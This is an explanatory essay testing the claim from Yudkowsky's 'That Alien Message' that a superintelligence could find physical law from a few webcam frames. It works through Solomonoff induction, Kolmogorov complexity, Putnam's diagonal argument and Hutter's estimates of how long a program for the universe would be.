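# Could a Superintelligent AI Find the Laws of Physics by Simulating Every Possible Universe?

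## The claim, its source and the premises it needs

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that far outperforms the best human minds in nearly every field. Some writers on artificial intelligence hold that such a mind could discover the laws of physics from very little data by considering ways the universe might work and discarding those that don't match its observations. Much of the discussion goes back to *That Alien Message* (2008), part essay and part short story, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long written on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would be considering general relativity by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple. He adds that it might do so after a single frame if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

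Newton's theory treats gravity as a force that pulls any two masses together, proportional to the product of the masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. General relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, treats gravity as the curvature of space and time around matter and energy. For slow objects in weak gravity, such as an apple falling in a room, the two theories predict almost exactly the same motion. The claim is therefore that a mind could arrive at Einstein's theory from a scene that Newton's theory is enough to explain.

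The choice of the third frame was probably deliberate, because three is the smallest number of positions from which anyone could work out that the apple speeds up as it falls. One frame gives the apple's position and two give its speed. If y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the heights in three frames a time t apart, the acceleration is (y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁)/t².

### The flickering stars

Yudkowsky leads up to the apple with a story. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand has Einstein's potential, astronomers see stars across the galaxy change brightness, one star each second, each by a factor of exactly 256. The bright and dim changes form a string of bits, which ends after a month and a half at 4,194,304 bits. The string nearly repeats every 32 bits and again every 16,384, so the analysts lay it out as a grid of 256 rows and 512 columns with 32 bits in each cell. The grid looks like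 a picture, except that neighbouring cells differ less along the rows than down the columns, which would be unexpected in an ordinary flat picture.

After years of work, two theories remain. In one, the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions of one kind and two of another. In the other, the grid encodes a cellular automaton, a grid in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from the current states of its neighbours. Teachers show bright students only the first 32 rows and test their models on the remaining 224, to guard against theories that merely memorise the data. Ten years later a second grid arrives, and after 128 bits it is clear that the objects in the 3+2-dimensional space have moved slightly, while none of the leading automata produces anything like the new grid. The third grid, another decade later, shows accelerations, and the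 physicists have to make major revisions to their equations of motion. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

The slow civilisation stands in for a fast machine. Yudkowsky thinks humanity would work out general relativity from the frames of the apple if it had ten years to study each one, and that a superintelligence could fit that much thinking into the gap between frames. A story cannot establish this, since its author chose both the data and what they would reveal. One reader objected in the comments that the people in the story do not begin with the signal alone, because they have lived amid sensory data far richer than anything from the stars, and that a mind confined to the signal would have had nothing to develop from. Yudkowsky argues in the essay that mathematicians who had never seen a solid object projected onto a flat surface would still have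 invented vector spaces and projections, and would have invented calculus without ever watching a billiard ball accelerate. This suggests that minds can imagine mathematics without seeing it at work, but it only partly answers the reader's objection, because mathematicians in any world have surroundings to abstract from.

### How much a bit can tell

Yudkowsky's superintelligence is Bayesian, meaning that it gives every hypothesis a probability and revises the probabilities by a fixed rule as data come in. The unit of data is the bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. The best questions cut the remaining possibilities in half, so twenty answers pick out one possibility from about a million. Yudkowsky accepts that a single bit can eliminate, on average, at most half of the remaining probability. Suppose that hypotheses with a combined probability p predict a 1 and all the others predict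 a 0. A 1 then eliminates 1 − p and a 0 eliminates p, so the expected amount eliminated is 2p(1 − p), which has a maximum of one half when p is one half.

Even if each bit can at most halve the possibilities, 4,194,304 bits could pick out one possibility among 2 to the power 4,194,304, a number with more than 1.26 million digits. A single uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits a pixel, contains even more, about 7.4 million bits. But Yudkowsky gives two reasons why data may convey less information than their size suggests. A redundant message conveys no more than its compressed version, and a bit uncorrelated with some quantity conveys nothing about it. The second reason is the one that matters for the apple, and critics have pressed it. In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, titotal (2023) remarks that a 400-megapixel camera is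 no help in a dark room with the lens cap on.

Yudkowsky uses simulation to show where the upper limit lies. Simulating a universe means running a program that generates its history, as a cellular automaton generates the history of its grid. The program has to contain laws, which fix how one state leads to the next, and initial conditions, which fix the state at the start. Newton's laws give the path of a thrown ball only once someone supplies its position and velocity, and they don't specify who threw it. A candidate universe is a program of this kind that generates a possible world history, or the probabilities of one, to compare with observations.

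Yudkowsky then asks the reader to imagine having infinite computing power, with which "you simulate all possible universes with simple physics" and look for those that contain an Earth whose stars flicker in the observed order. A bit gives information about a feature of the environment if the two correlate even slightly across all computable universes, weighted by their simplicity. This ideal is formally called Solomonoff induction. It makes predictions using every program consistent with the data, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Yudkowsky is glad that it is only a formalism, because carrying it out literally would create every computable sentient being inside the calculation.

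He does not expect any real mind, even a superintelligence, to come remotely close to this ceiling on how efficiently it can use its sensory data. He stops short of saying that none ever will only because he distrusts his ability to set limits on such minds. He would still bet money on it, though "not at very extreme odds". This barely weakens the webcam claim, since a mind could fall very far short of the ideal and still use what it sees far better than a human physicist does.

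### Four claims about the apple

Debates about the apple mix up four claims, which need different support.

With unlimited computation, the data would be enough to find the law. This claim is about the information in the data, and it could be true even if no machine capable of the search could ever exist. The passage on infinite computing power supports only this claim.

Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would have the right law under consideration, though he grants in the same sentence that Newtonian mechanics might remain the dominant hypothesis. In its weakest form, the claim is almost trivial. Riemann had worked out the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein had a use for it, and a mind that writes down mathematical structures one after another will eventually reach Einstein's equations, even if the camera shows only a blank screen. The claim has content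 only if "under consideration" means that the data have given the theory a probability worth attending to.

A much stronger claim is that a real superintelligence would rank the right law first. Yudkowsky does not say this about the apple. The claim would need either data for which relativity and its rivals make different predictions, or a reason to prefer relativity before any such data arrive.

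A real superintelligence would find the law by literal enumeration, running every candidate universe and keeping those that match. This is brute-force search, which nobody in the story attempts. The physicists there guess at a geometry, try simple equations and borrow mathematics that others invented for other purposes. This is guided search, which uses structure in the problem, such as symmetry or locality, to skip most candidates. Proving that brute-force search is hopeless would therefore not refute the webcam claim, nor would proving that the ideal search always succeeds establish it.

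Versions of the claim also differ in how much data the machine starts with. In one it has three frames of an apple, and in another it has all recorded human data, including centuries of planetary positions, the spectra of stars, the debris of particle collisions and physics textbooks. A machine with all of this could look up general relativity instead of rediscovering it. The interesting question is whether it could find the laws that physicists still lack, such as one that joins gravity to quantum mechanics.

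### The video-stream version

A participant in a discussion on LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky's essays are mainly read, went further than the essay does. This writer argued that a few minutes of almost any video would be enough to derive Newtonian physics, and probably relativity and quantum physics too. In the writer's view, scientists needed experiments more to create consensus among themselves than to find the theories. The writer's example was Einstein, said to have worked from thought experiments and a few known facts about light.

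The argument depends on program length. With unlimited computing power, a simulation of bodies moving under relativity would take fewer than 500 lines of Python, and few programs that short would reproduce a given video. An opponent replied that a great many wrong models would also fit a short clip, especially a noisy one, just as a few draws from a pack of cards fit many rules besides the real one. The response was that those models are far longer, since a neural network usually takes up megabytes, while general relativity needs only a few thousand bits.

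These figures are guesses, and they are hard to reconcile. Five hundred lines of 30 characters, at 8 bits a character, come to 120,000 bits before compression. The program also generates only the motion of some bodies, while a video contains an apple with a skin, a lamp and lens distortion. So the argument gives much more reason to think that the equations of relativity are short than that a short program reproduces the video.

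The same participant was willing to bet that within 15 years AI models would derive relativity-like behaviour from video alone. The bet is weaker than the claim behind it, since it doesn't limit the amount of video or require Einstein's equations. Actual work of this kind has started with simpler problems. Columbia Engineering describes a program that received raw video of a double pendulum and estimated that 4.7 numbers were needed to describe its state at any moment, when the correct answer is four. The participant expressly declined to say that any machine could achieve the ideal Bayesian search.

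### The five premises

With its assumptions written out, the argument that a superintelligent AI could find the laws of physics by searching through possible universes looks like this:

1. A program can generate our universe's history or its statistics (the computability premise).
2. This program is short (the simplicity premise).
3. The available observations separate the true law from rivals of similar length (the evidence premise).
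4. A physically possible machine could carry out the search (the compute premise).
5. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the design of AI systems so that each generation speeds up the next, would produce such a machine or such a search method (the self-improvement premise).
6. Therefore, recursive self-improvement would produce an AI able to find the laws of physics by searching through possible universes.

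Yudkowsky does not set out the argument in this form. He assumes the computability premise when he restricts the search to computable universes, and he asserts something close to the simplicity premise when he writes that the physics of our universe "is not that complicated in an absolute sense".

If the computability premise is false, no program expresses the true law, so no amount of computing power will find it. The search would still return the program that best imitates the data so far, and the output might not show that it is only an imitation. The premise includes the words "or its statistics" because quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for many events. A program may be able to calculate those probabilities even if no program shorter than a full list of the outcomes could reproduce them.

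The simplicity premise matters because the search tries the shortest programs first. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so a hundred extra bits multiply the candidates by about 10³⁰. If the true program is long, the search has to go through an astronomical number of wrong ones before reaching it. It also needs more data. Yudkowsky argues in another essay, *Occam's Razor*, that the more complex an explanation is, the more evidence it takes just to find it among the possible beliefs. Each bit of relevant evidence halves the candidates, so singling out one string of n bits from all the others of that length takes n bits of evidence. The premise could also hold for the laws but fail for the whole program, if the laws fit on a page but the initial conditions would fill a library.

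If the evidence premise fails instead, the search ends with several programs of about the same length that all match the observations but disagree about something nobody has observed. Philosophers call this underdetermination. A superintelligence could still have the right law on its list, but it would have no good reason to rank that law first. Whether the premise holds depends on which observations are available, so it could easily fail for three frames even if it holds for everything that telescopes and colliders have recorded.

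Without the compute premise, the passage on infinite computing power may still be correct about an ideal mind, but it has no consequences for any machine. Brute-force search depends most on this premise. A guided search might need far less computation, but anyone who relies on one has to explain what structure lets it skip candidates and how the machine could know about that structure before it knew the physics.

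*That Alien Message* does not use the self-improvement premise. The premise matters to the argument about self-improving AI because a search beyond today's computers might be feasible on computers that later AI systems design. If the premise is false, AI research may never produce the necessary machine, even if one is physically possible, so the conclusion about self-improving AI no longer follows. Even if the premise is true, no generation of AI, however quickly it arrives, can build a machine that runs through all the candidates if such a machine is physically impossible. The argument would then depend entirely on a better search method.

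## The ideal search over all programs

The search that Yudkowsky imagines running on infinite computing power has an exact definition. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1964, and Leonid Levin made it rigorous a few years later. They treated everything the observer has seen as one string of bits, and the task is to predict the next bit. The search runs on a universal computer, which can run any program that any other computer can run.

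### From a list of programs to a prediction

A program is a string of bits, so a machine can list all programs in order of length: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on. Most of these strings do nothing useful, but the list includes a program for every universe that a program can generate.

The machine has to run the programs in turns, which is called dovetailing. If it ran each program to its end before starting the next, it could get stuck on one that runs for ever without printing anything, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can pick out all such programs in advance. Schmidhuber's *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (1997) describes a schedule in which the first program gets every second step, the second gets every second one of the remaining steps, and so on. The tenth program then gets one step in 1,024, and the hundredth gets one in about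 10³⁰. A program far down the list runs extremely slowly, but it keeps getting turns, so it eventually prints everything it would have printed by itself, even if other programs never stop.

Schmidhuber points out that the master program is very short, since it only has to count through the strings and divide the computing steps among them. Generating every computable universe therefore takes far less information than generating one particular universe with all its accidents. This doesn't help the searcher find the laws of physics, because the output contains all the other universes too. Zenil (2012) remarks in *Introducing the Computable Universe* that the question would then be how to distinguish our universe from any other.

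The searcher does this with the observations. The machine compares each program's output with the observed string and discards the program at the first bit that differs. Each survivor gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, defines the total weight of a string x as

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

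This is the probability that the computer's output begins with x if coin tosses supply its program. A particular 20-bit program comes up about once in a million tries. The weights add up to at most 1 because the sum leaves out any program that adds bits to a shorter one already included.

The probability that the next bit is a 1 is M(x1)/M(x), the total weight of the programs that print x and then a 1, divided by the total weight of all programs that print x. Suppose only two programs fit the data, one of 10 bits that prints a 1 next and one of 13 bits that prints a 0. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, so the probability of a 1 is 8/9. If the next bit is a 0, it rules out the shorter program.

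Some candidates predict probabilities instead of definite bits, as quantum mechanics does. The machine multiplies each such candidate's weight by the probability the candidate gave to each observed bit. After ten bits, a candidate that gave each one a probability of 0.9 keeps about 35 percent of its weight, while one that gave each a probability of 0.5 keeps about 0.1 percent.

### A universe with 256 possible laws

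Anyone can do the search by hand for an elementary cellular automaton, which is a row of cells that each contain a 0 or a 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new state from the current states of the cell and its left and right neighbours. Three cells can form 8 patterns, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A rule's number is usually its eight outputs, listed from pattern 111 down to 000 and read as a binary number.

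Suppose that the true law is rule 30, which Zenil cites as a very simple program whose behaviour is extremely hard to predict, and that the first row is a single 1 among 0s. Without the surrounding 0s, the next three rows are 111, 11001 and 1101111. The second row shows what the rule does with 000, 001, 010 and 100. Each newly seen neighbourhood halves the number of surviving rules, so 16 of the 256 remain. The third row adds 011, 110 and 111, which leaves only rules 30 and 62. The fourth row eliminates neither, because it comes from neighbourhoods already seen. The two rules differ only in what they do with 101, which first appears in the fourth row, so the fifth row is the first to differ between them. The search needed only one output for each of the eight neighbourhoods, since the other outputs repeated known results.

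Other data never determine which law is true. Suppose the true law is rule 240, which copies every cell one place to the right, and the first row is 101 surrounded by 0s. The two 1s then move right forever with a single 0 between them, so the three neighbourhoods that contain adjacent 1s never occur.

| Neighbourhood | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
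| Output under rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Output visible in the moving pair | never seen | never seen | 1 | 1 | never seen | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 5 of the 8 outputs known, 2³ = 8 rules fit: 48, 56, 112, 120, 176, 184, 240 and 248. A billion more rows would not rule out any of them, because all eight produce the same rows from this first row. They differ in what would happen to two 1s side by side. Under rule 240 both 1s move together, under rule 184 the leading 1 moves and the other stays, and under rule 48 one of them disappears. Someone who can only watch will therefore never find the true rule, while an experimenter who could set up three 1s in a row would find it after one step.

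If the neighbourhood has five cells instead of three, there are 32 patterns and 2³² (about 4.3 billion) rules. The searcher has to see 32 outputs instead of 8, while the list of candidates is nearly 17 million times longer. In this toy case, a searcher who knows that the law is a table of this kind can skip the list and fill in the entries as the data arrive, but the ideal search starts without that knowledge.

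### Kolmogorov complexity and the choice of computer

Each of the 256 rules takes 8 bits to write down, but programs in general differ in length. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million 0s has a very low complexity, because a short program can print 0 a million times. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. There are fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand n-bit strings can be produced by a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string. If the simplicity premise is true, our universe is therefore in a very small minority.

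No algorithm can find the shortest program for arbitrary data. Dovetailing finds shorter and shorter programs for a string, but a shorter one that is still running may print the string later. Schmidhuber concludes that physicists cannot expect to find the most compact description of our universe. They might find it by luck, but they would have no general way to confirm that nothing shorter exists.

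Program length also depends on the computer. Any universal computer can run another's programs with the help of a translator, so an object's complexity on one exceeds its complexity on the other by at most the translator's length. This constant is the same for all objects, and it matters less as strings get longer. But the philosopher Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, warns that it can still matter, because for any one string the choice of computer can make the difference arbitrarily large. Someone could design a universal computer with general relativity built in as a single short instruction, and on that machine relativity would be among the simplest of all theories. With a translator of 1,000 bits, a theory's weight can differ between two computers by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. The evidence premise is about rivals "of similar length", which has no exact meaning until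 someone chooses a computer.

### How wrong the predictions can be

Solomonoff proved that the ideal search's total error is limited, however long the search runs. The argument is short if a K-bit program determines every bit of the data and the searcher always bets on whichever value of the next bit has more weight. Each wrong bet then eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight started at no more than 1, so after m wrong bets it is at most 2^(−m). But the true program is never eliminated, and its weight is 2^(−K), so the total cannot fall below that and m cannot exceed K. In a universe with a 16,000-bit program, the searcher would make at most 16,000 wrong bets.

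Solomonoff's theorem also covers universes governed by chance. Let μ be the true process, which gives each possible next bit its real probability, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that computes those probabilities. At each step, take the difference between the search's probability of a 0 and the true probability, and square it. Hutter gives the bound on the expected total of these squares over all time:

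total expected squared error ≤ K(μ) × (ln 2)/2 + a constant.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the bound without the division by two, because it adds up the errors for both symbols. With the division, the bound is about 5,500 if K(μ) is 16,000 bits, ignoring the constant. A prediction that is off by 0.1 adds the square of that error, 0.01, to the total. The expected number of predictions that are off by 0.1 or more, over an infinite future, is therefore at most about 550,000, which is less than the number of bits in an uncompressed webcam frame.

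The bound holds because the true process, μ, is itself one of the candidates in the mixture. Its weight is about 2^(−K(μ)), and the other candidates can only add to the total, so the mixture gives any string at least that fraction of the probability that μ gives it. This leads to a limit on errors if each prediction is scored by its log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the bit that occurred. The loss is 0 for a correct prediction made with certainty, 1 bit for a prediction at even odds, and 6.6 bits when the actual outcome was given a probability of 1 percent. Over a string of any length, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of μ by at most about K(μ) bits. The expected excess at each step is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In natural logarithms, this divergence is at least twice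 the squared error. K(μ) bits is K(μ) × ln 2 in natural logarithms, so the total expected squared error is at most about half of that, which is the bound.

The proof requires only that the true process have some positive weight. Giving short programs more weight just tightens the bound when the true program is short. Sterkenburg therefore doubts that Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, helps explain why the method predicts well.

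The bound guarantees less for physics than it may seem to. K(μ) is the length of the shortest description of the whole process that produced the data, including the room and the camera as well as the laws. The next section considers how long that description has to be. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes the theorem as the justification for using the method on long sequences of low complexity, and three frames of an apple may not be such a sequence. The bound also doesn't limit when the errors occur. They could all come after a billion good predictions, if the universe contains something that has not yet shown up in the data.

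The theorem guarantees good predictions, but not a law that anyone could read. The search produces a weighted mixture of infinitely many programs. In the example of the moving pair, all eight rules would stay in the mixture forever, even while its predictions were almost perfect. Solomonoff intended this, and described his methods as "meant to bypass the explicit formulation of scientific laws". A physicist who wanted the law would still have to pick a program out of the mixture and work out what it means.

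### Guessing the first program that fits

A learner who wants a single answer can use a simpler procedure. It goes through the list in order, guesses the first candidate that fits all the data so far, and moves on only when that candidate fails. E. Mark Gold analysed this procedure, called identification by enumeration, in 1967. Suppose the right candidate is number 1,000. Each of the 999 before it either fails at some point or matches the data for ever. The learner therefore changes its guess at most 999 times before settling on a candidate that always matches the data.

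But the learner never knows that this has happened. Legg (2018) makes the same point about predictors in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*: they may stop making errors without anyone being able to tell. A searcher who tries the automaton rules in numerical order would guess rule 30 after the third row even if the true rule were 62, because both rules produce the same first three rows. Here the doubt ends once all eight neighbourhoods have appeared, because the searcher knows that there are only 256 rules. An infinite list always contains more candidates that match all the data so far but make wrong predictions later.

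Gold's standard of success is also weaker than finding the law. With the moving pair, the same searcher would settle permanently on rule 48, although the true law is rule 240. This meets Gold's standard because rule 48 generates the whole sequence correctly.

The method works only for suitable classes of candidates. Gold studied how a learner could identify a language from its sentences. *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) recounts his proof that this is impossible in general, even for quite simple families of languages, when the learner sees only examples that belong to the language. For example, suppose the hidden set is either all the whole numbers or the whole numbers up to some limit, and the learner has seen every number from 1 to 50. If the learner guesses "all of them", an adversary can repeat those fifty numbers until the guess changes to "up to 50", and then present 51. The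 adversary can continue this way forever, and a learner who never guesses "all of them" fails if that is the truth. Physicists face a similar difficulty because an event that nobody has ever seen may be impossible or only rare.

Sequences of bits avoid this problem, because every wrong candidate eventually predicts a wrong bit. But enumeration also requires every candidate on the list to always produce its next output, and no program can list all the candidates that do. Suppose a program could list them as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, where each is a function that gives an output for every whole number. The function whose output for n is fₙ(n) + 1 would then also be computable and give an output for every whole number, but it would differ from every function on the list. A machine's list must therefore either leave out some computable universes or include programs that get stuck.

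### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam used the same device in an argument about prediction, directed against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Carnap sought a formula for how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Putnam reasoned that if there were one correct formula, a machine that used it would be the cleverest possible learning machine. As Sterkenburg explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Putnam required such a machine to eventually pick up any computable pattern and to be computable itself.

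No machine can meet both conditions, because for any computable predictor we can build a computable sequence whose pattern it never learns. We build the sequence one bit at a time. At each step, we compute the probability that the predictor gives to a 1, then write a 0 if that probability is more than one half and a 1 otherwise. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never gives a probability of more than one half to the bit that comes next.

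Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proved that a sequence contrived in this way need not be very complicated. A program for it consists of the predictor's program and a few fixed instructions for reversing its output, so every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n.

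Legg also proved that a complexity only slightly above n is enough. His predictor runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel and stores the number of them that never stop printing. For n = 16,000, the predictor would take up only about two kilobytes. Putnam's argument therefore doesn't rule out a fairly small program that covers every universe that simple, given unlimited time. But no algorithm can work out the stored number for every n, so Legg's proof doesn't show how to write the program.

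The ideal search learns every computable sequence, so by Putnam's argument no machine can carry it out. Levin's version comes close. Dovetailing keeps finding more programs that print x and never has to discard one, so a machine can approach M(x) from below. But a prediction is the ratio of two such quantities, and that ratio can rise or fall while both are still growing. Sterkenburg proves that a machine can only produce estimates that eventually converge on the predictions, with no way to determine how close they are.

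A real predictor has to stop and output a number. A machine can follow the procedure only if a computable rule determines when to stop, and in that case the predictor is computable and Putnam's proof applies to it.

Putnam thought that scientists do better because they propose theories and accept the first one that fits the evidence. He argued that this method will settle on any true computable hypothesis that someone eventually proposes. Sterkenburg answers that this argument does not show an advantage for human science, because any particular way of proposing theories has the same limits, and a mixture over the same theories would do as well.

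No actual machine can therefore succeed in every computable universe, but the webcam claim only requires one that can succeed in ours. The sequence in Putnam's proof depends on the predictor's own output at every step, and there is no reason to think that our physics depends on a particular computer's predictions in this way. The proof therefore leaves open whether a machine could succeed in our universe.

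### What time-limited versions keep

A search becomes computable if it includes only programs up to a fixed length and allows each a fixed number of steps per bit of output, and much of the guarantee still holds. Sterkenburg shows that for any pool of predictors, the mixture's total log loss exceeds each member's by at most minus the logarithm of that member's initial weight. For a 16,000-bit program with the usual weight, the excess is at most 16,000 bits. This bound holds for every possible string of data, so the searcher can predict almost as well as the best program in the pool even if the program that generates our universe is not in the pool, or if the computability premise is false and no such program exists.

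The guarantee covers only programs in the pool. Putnam's construction still produces a sequence that the mixture fails to predict, but computing that sequence requires running the whole pool for every bit, which takes longer than the pool's time limit allows. Legg notes that his results hold for measures of complexity that take computing time into account. Raising the time limit adds more universes to the pool, but others will always need more time.

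Solomonoff called his ideal a "gold standard" for systems that learn from data, which suggests judging real systems by how closely they approximate it. Sterkenburg objects that any computable prediction method counts as a finite approximation to the ideal if we can freely choose the universal computer and the limits. Saying that an AI system approximates Solomonoff induction therefore tells us very little about what it can learn.

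Another approach is to give slow programs less weight instead of cutting them off. Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* adapts Levin search, which divides computing time among programs, to generate each universe as quickly as its fastest program would alone, up to a constant factor. The resulting weights, which he calls the speed prior, favour futures that short, fast programs can compute.

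Solomonoff's weights and the speed prior also lead to different expectations about physics. From the speed prior, Schmidhuber derives that the radioactive decay of atoms, which standard quantum mechanics treats as random, must follow a hidden pattern that a short, fast program produces. Solomonoff's weights don't require this, because they depend only on length. A searcher who adopts the speed prior to save computing time therefore also assumes something about nature that is false if radioactive decay is truly random.

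## What a candidate universe has to specify

*A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (Hutter, 2010) lists five things that the program behind an observer's data has to specify: the initial conditions, the law that turns one state into the next, the observer's location, the outcomes of random events, and what the observer can perceive.

In Hutter's version, a candidate's observer location is a separate program that encodes where the observer is and how it perceives. The program reads the simulated universe and prints what the observer would record. For a webcam, it contains the camera's position and direction and the way the sensor turns light into numbers. The searcher can't test a candidate without this program, because the laws describe particles and fields while the data are pixels.

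### A theory that contains everything

Hutter uses an extreme case to explain why the location matters. Writing the whole numbers in binary (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on) and joining them together gives the string 11011100101... A few lines of code can generate this string, which contains every finite sequence of bits. If a digital film could record our universe from beginning to end, the string would contain that film too, so this tiny program would already describe our universe perfectly.

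It also predicts nothing, because whatever the observer has seen so far appears in the string countless times, sometimes followed by a 0 and sometimes by a 1. To predict the next bit, the observer would have to know which of these places is the right one. The film is a binary number, so someone could find it by counting up to that number, but writing the number down takes as many bits as the film.

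The master program that runs every computable universe has a milder form of the same defect, because specifying one universe in its output takes about as many bits as that universe's own program.

### The shortest total wins

Hutter therefore counts the observer's part in the length of a theory. Among candidates that reproduce all the data, his rule selects the one for which the universe program and the observer program have the smallest total length. Most real theories get some of the data wrong or don't cover them, so he adds a table of corrections:

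total length = universe program + observer program + table of errors.

Hutter's example compares the Earth-centred and Sun-centred models of the planets, using the astronomical tables available in 1600. The Earth-centred model gives positions in our sky almost directly. The Sun-centred model needs extra code to convert its positions into the view from a moving Earth, so it wins only if it saves more than that code's length in the rest of its program or in its table of errors. Hutter thinks the errors clearly decide the comparison in its favour. Einstein's theory likewise gets more digits of the planets' positions right than Newton's, so it needs a shorter table. If two theories get the same digits right, their tables are equal and only program length counts.

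If a theory gives probabilities, its total log loss on the data replaces the table. Hutter illustrates this with the string 1100100100001111110110101000. A theory that treats the string as coin tosses is very short but needs 28 bits for the outcomes. The string is also the start of π in binary, so a program that calculates π is longer but needs no bits for the outcomes. If the program is 300 bits longer than the coin-toss theory, the coin-toss theory has the shorter total for the first 300 digits, and the π program has the shorter total after that.

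### Guesses at the length

Hutter also guesses how long the laws are. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that general relativity and the Standard Model, the current theory of all known particles and every force except gravity, together form a complete theory. The equations fit on one line, and the 20 or so constants that physicists have to measure bring this to about a page. Defining the symbols takes another page, and defining numbers and sets takes a third page. A program that uses all this to simulate the universe would take about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes (160,000 bits). He conjectures that the shortest such program might be only a tenth as long, or 16,000 bits. He calls these figures "only a quick rule-of-thumb guess" and admits that it isn't clear how the equations lead to a program.

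Specifying the location seems to take few bits by comparison. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed. If the observer program sorts them by the date they formed, the Sun's place in the list takes about 75 bits. Picking out Earth among eight planets takes 3 more, and one person among seven billion takes 33. These are rough guesses too, and Hutter calls the number of stars very crude, but doubling it would add only one bit. Giving coordinates instead would take more bits. Three coordinates of space and one of time would take only about 820 bits for the whole observable universe, even at the Planck scale, where current theories stop being reliable.

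But a program can use a star's place in a list only if it can identify stars. Hutter's 111 bits don't include the code to find stars, planets and people in a simulation of quantum fields, or the code to turn one person's surroundings into a stream of data.

Forum debates about the falling apple have centred on this missing code. The participant who expected a few minutes of video to reveal relativity put the theory's length at under 10,000 bits. Another guessed that general relativity or a quantum field theory (the Standard Model is one) would fit in less than a kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits. An opponent replied that the rules linking the laws to the pixels would make up most of the program's length. The program also has to specify that a camera is taking a picture and that the planet is about the size of Earth and has apples on it. Since the ideal search penalises every bit equally, the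 opponent expected it to prefer programs with more complicated laws and simpler rules for the camera.

The defender answered that a hundred or a thousand rules, each about as long as Newton's physics, might be enough, and suggested a megabyte. Nobody in the exchange calculated any of these figures. A megabyte is 8 million bits, which is 500 times Hutter's best case for the laws and more than the 7.4 million bits in an uncompressed webcam frame. If the defender is right, a program that lists the pixels of one frame is shorter than the true program. The true laws would become the shortest explanation only for a longer recording, where the same rules account for many frames.

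### Short laws and long histories

A candidate that simulates everything from the beginning wouldn't need a description of apples, because they would grow in the simulation. But it would need every detail that led to this particular apple, and a short law doesn't supply those.

Even when a universe's law fits on one line, its starting state can contain most of the information needed to reproduce its history. For example, the state could be a number between 0 and 1, and the law could double it at every step and drop the whole-number part. If an observer sees a 1 when the number is at least one half and a 0 otherwise, the observations are the binary digits of the starting number. If that number is 1/3, the observer sees 010101, repeating forever, and a short program generates the whole history. If the digits came from coin tosses, almost certainly no program much shorter than the history can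 reproduce it.

This law is chaotic, meaning that small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Two universes whose starting numbers first differ in the thirtieth digit look identical for 29 steps and can then have nothing in common. Chaos reveals ever finer details of the starting state but adds no information, so the history is complex only if those details are.

Nobody knows how many bits it would take to specify the initial state of our universe. Cosmologists generally think that the early universe was almost uniform and that galaxies grew from tiny quantum fluctuations in it. If so, the initial conditions could have a short description. But the fluctuations would be random outcomes, and a program that reproduced our sky exactly would have to list them.

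Recording random outcomes quickly takes more bits than stating the laws. A typical household smoke detector contains americium in which about 37,000 atoms decay every second. If the times of these decays are random, recording one second of them to the nearest microsecond takes about 230,000 bits, more than Hutter's 160,000 bits for the laws of the universe. He accepts that randomness adds an enormous number of bits to every current candidate for a theory of everything. But the number is the same for all theories that give the events the same probabilities, so it doesn't affect the choice among them.

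In real systems, chaos and randomness combine. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) points out that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than guesses based on a place's past climate. More intelligence would help only slightly, because if an error doubles every day, each extra day of reliable forecast requires measurements twice as precise. An error the width of an atom grows to a metre after 33 doublings, and Heisenberg's uncertainty principle guarantees that some errors on the atomic scale will remain.

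A candidate with the right laws will still produce the wrong weather unless it also has the right initial state and the right random outcomes. A searcher who discards each program at its first wrong bit would therefore discard a program whose laws are right.

### Matching the universe exactly

The forum post *To MIRI-style folk, you can’t simulate the universe from the beginning* concludes that no being, however intelligent, can exactly simulate our universe from the start. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the post addresses proposals for safe AI in which the AI would locate a particular person inside a computation of the entire universe. The author argues that a simulator inside the universe has no room for a copy of the universe, and that chaos amplifies details that nobody can recover.

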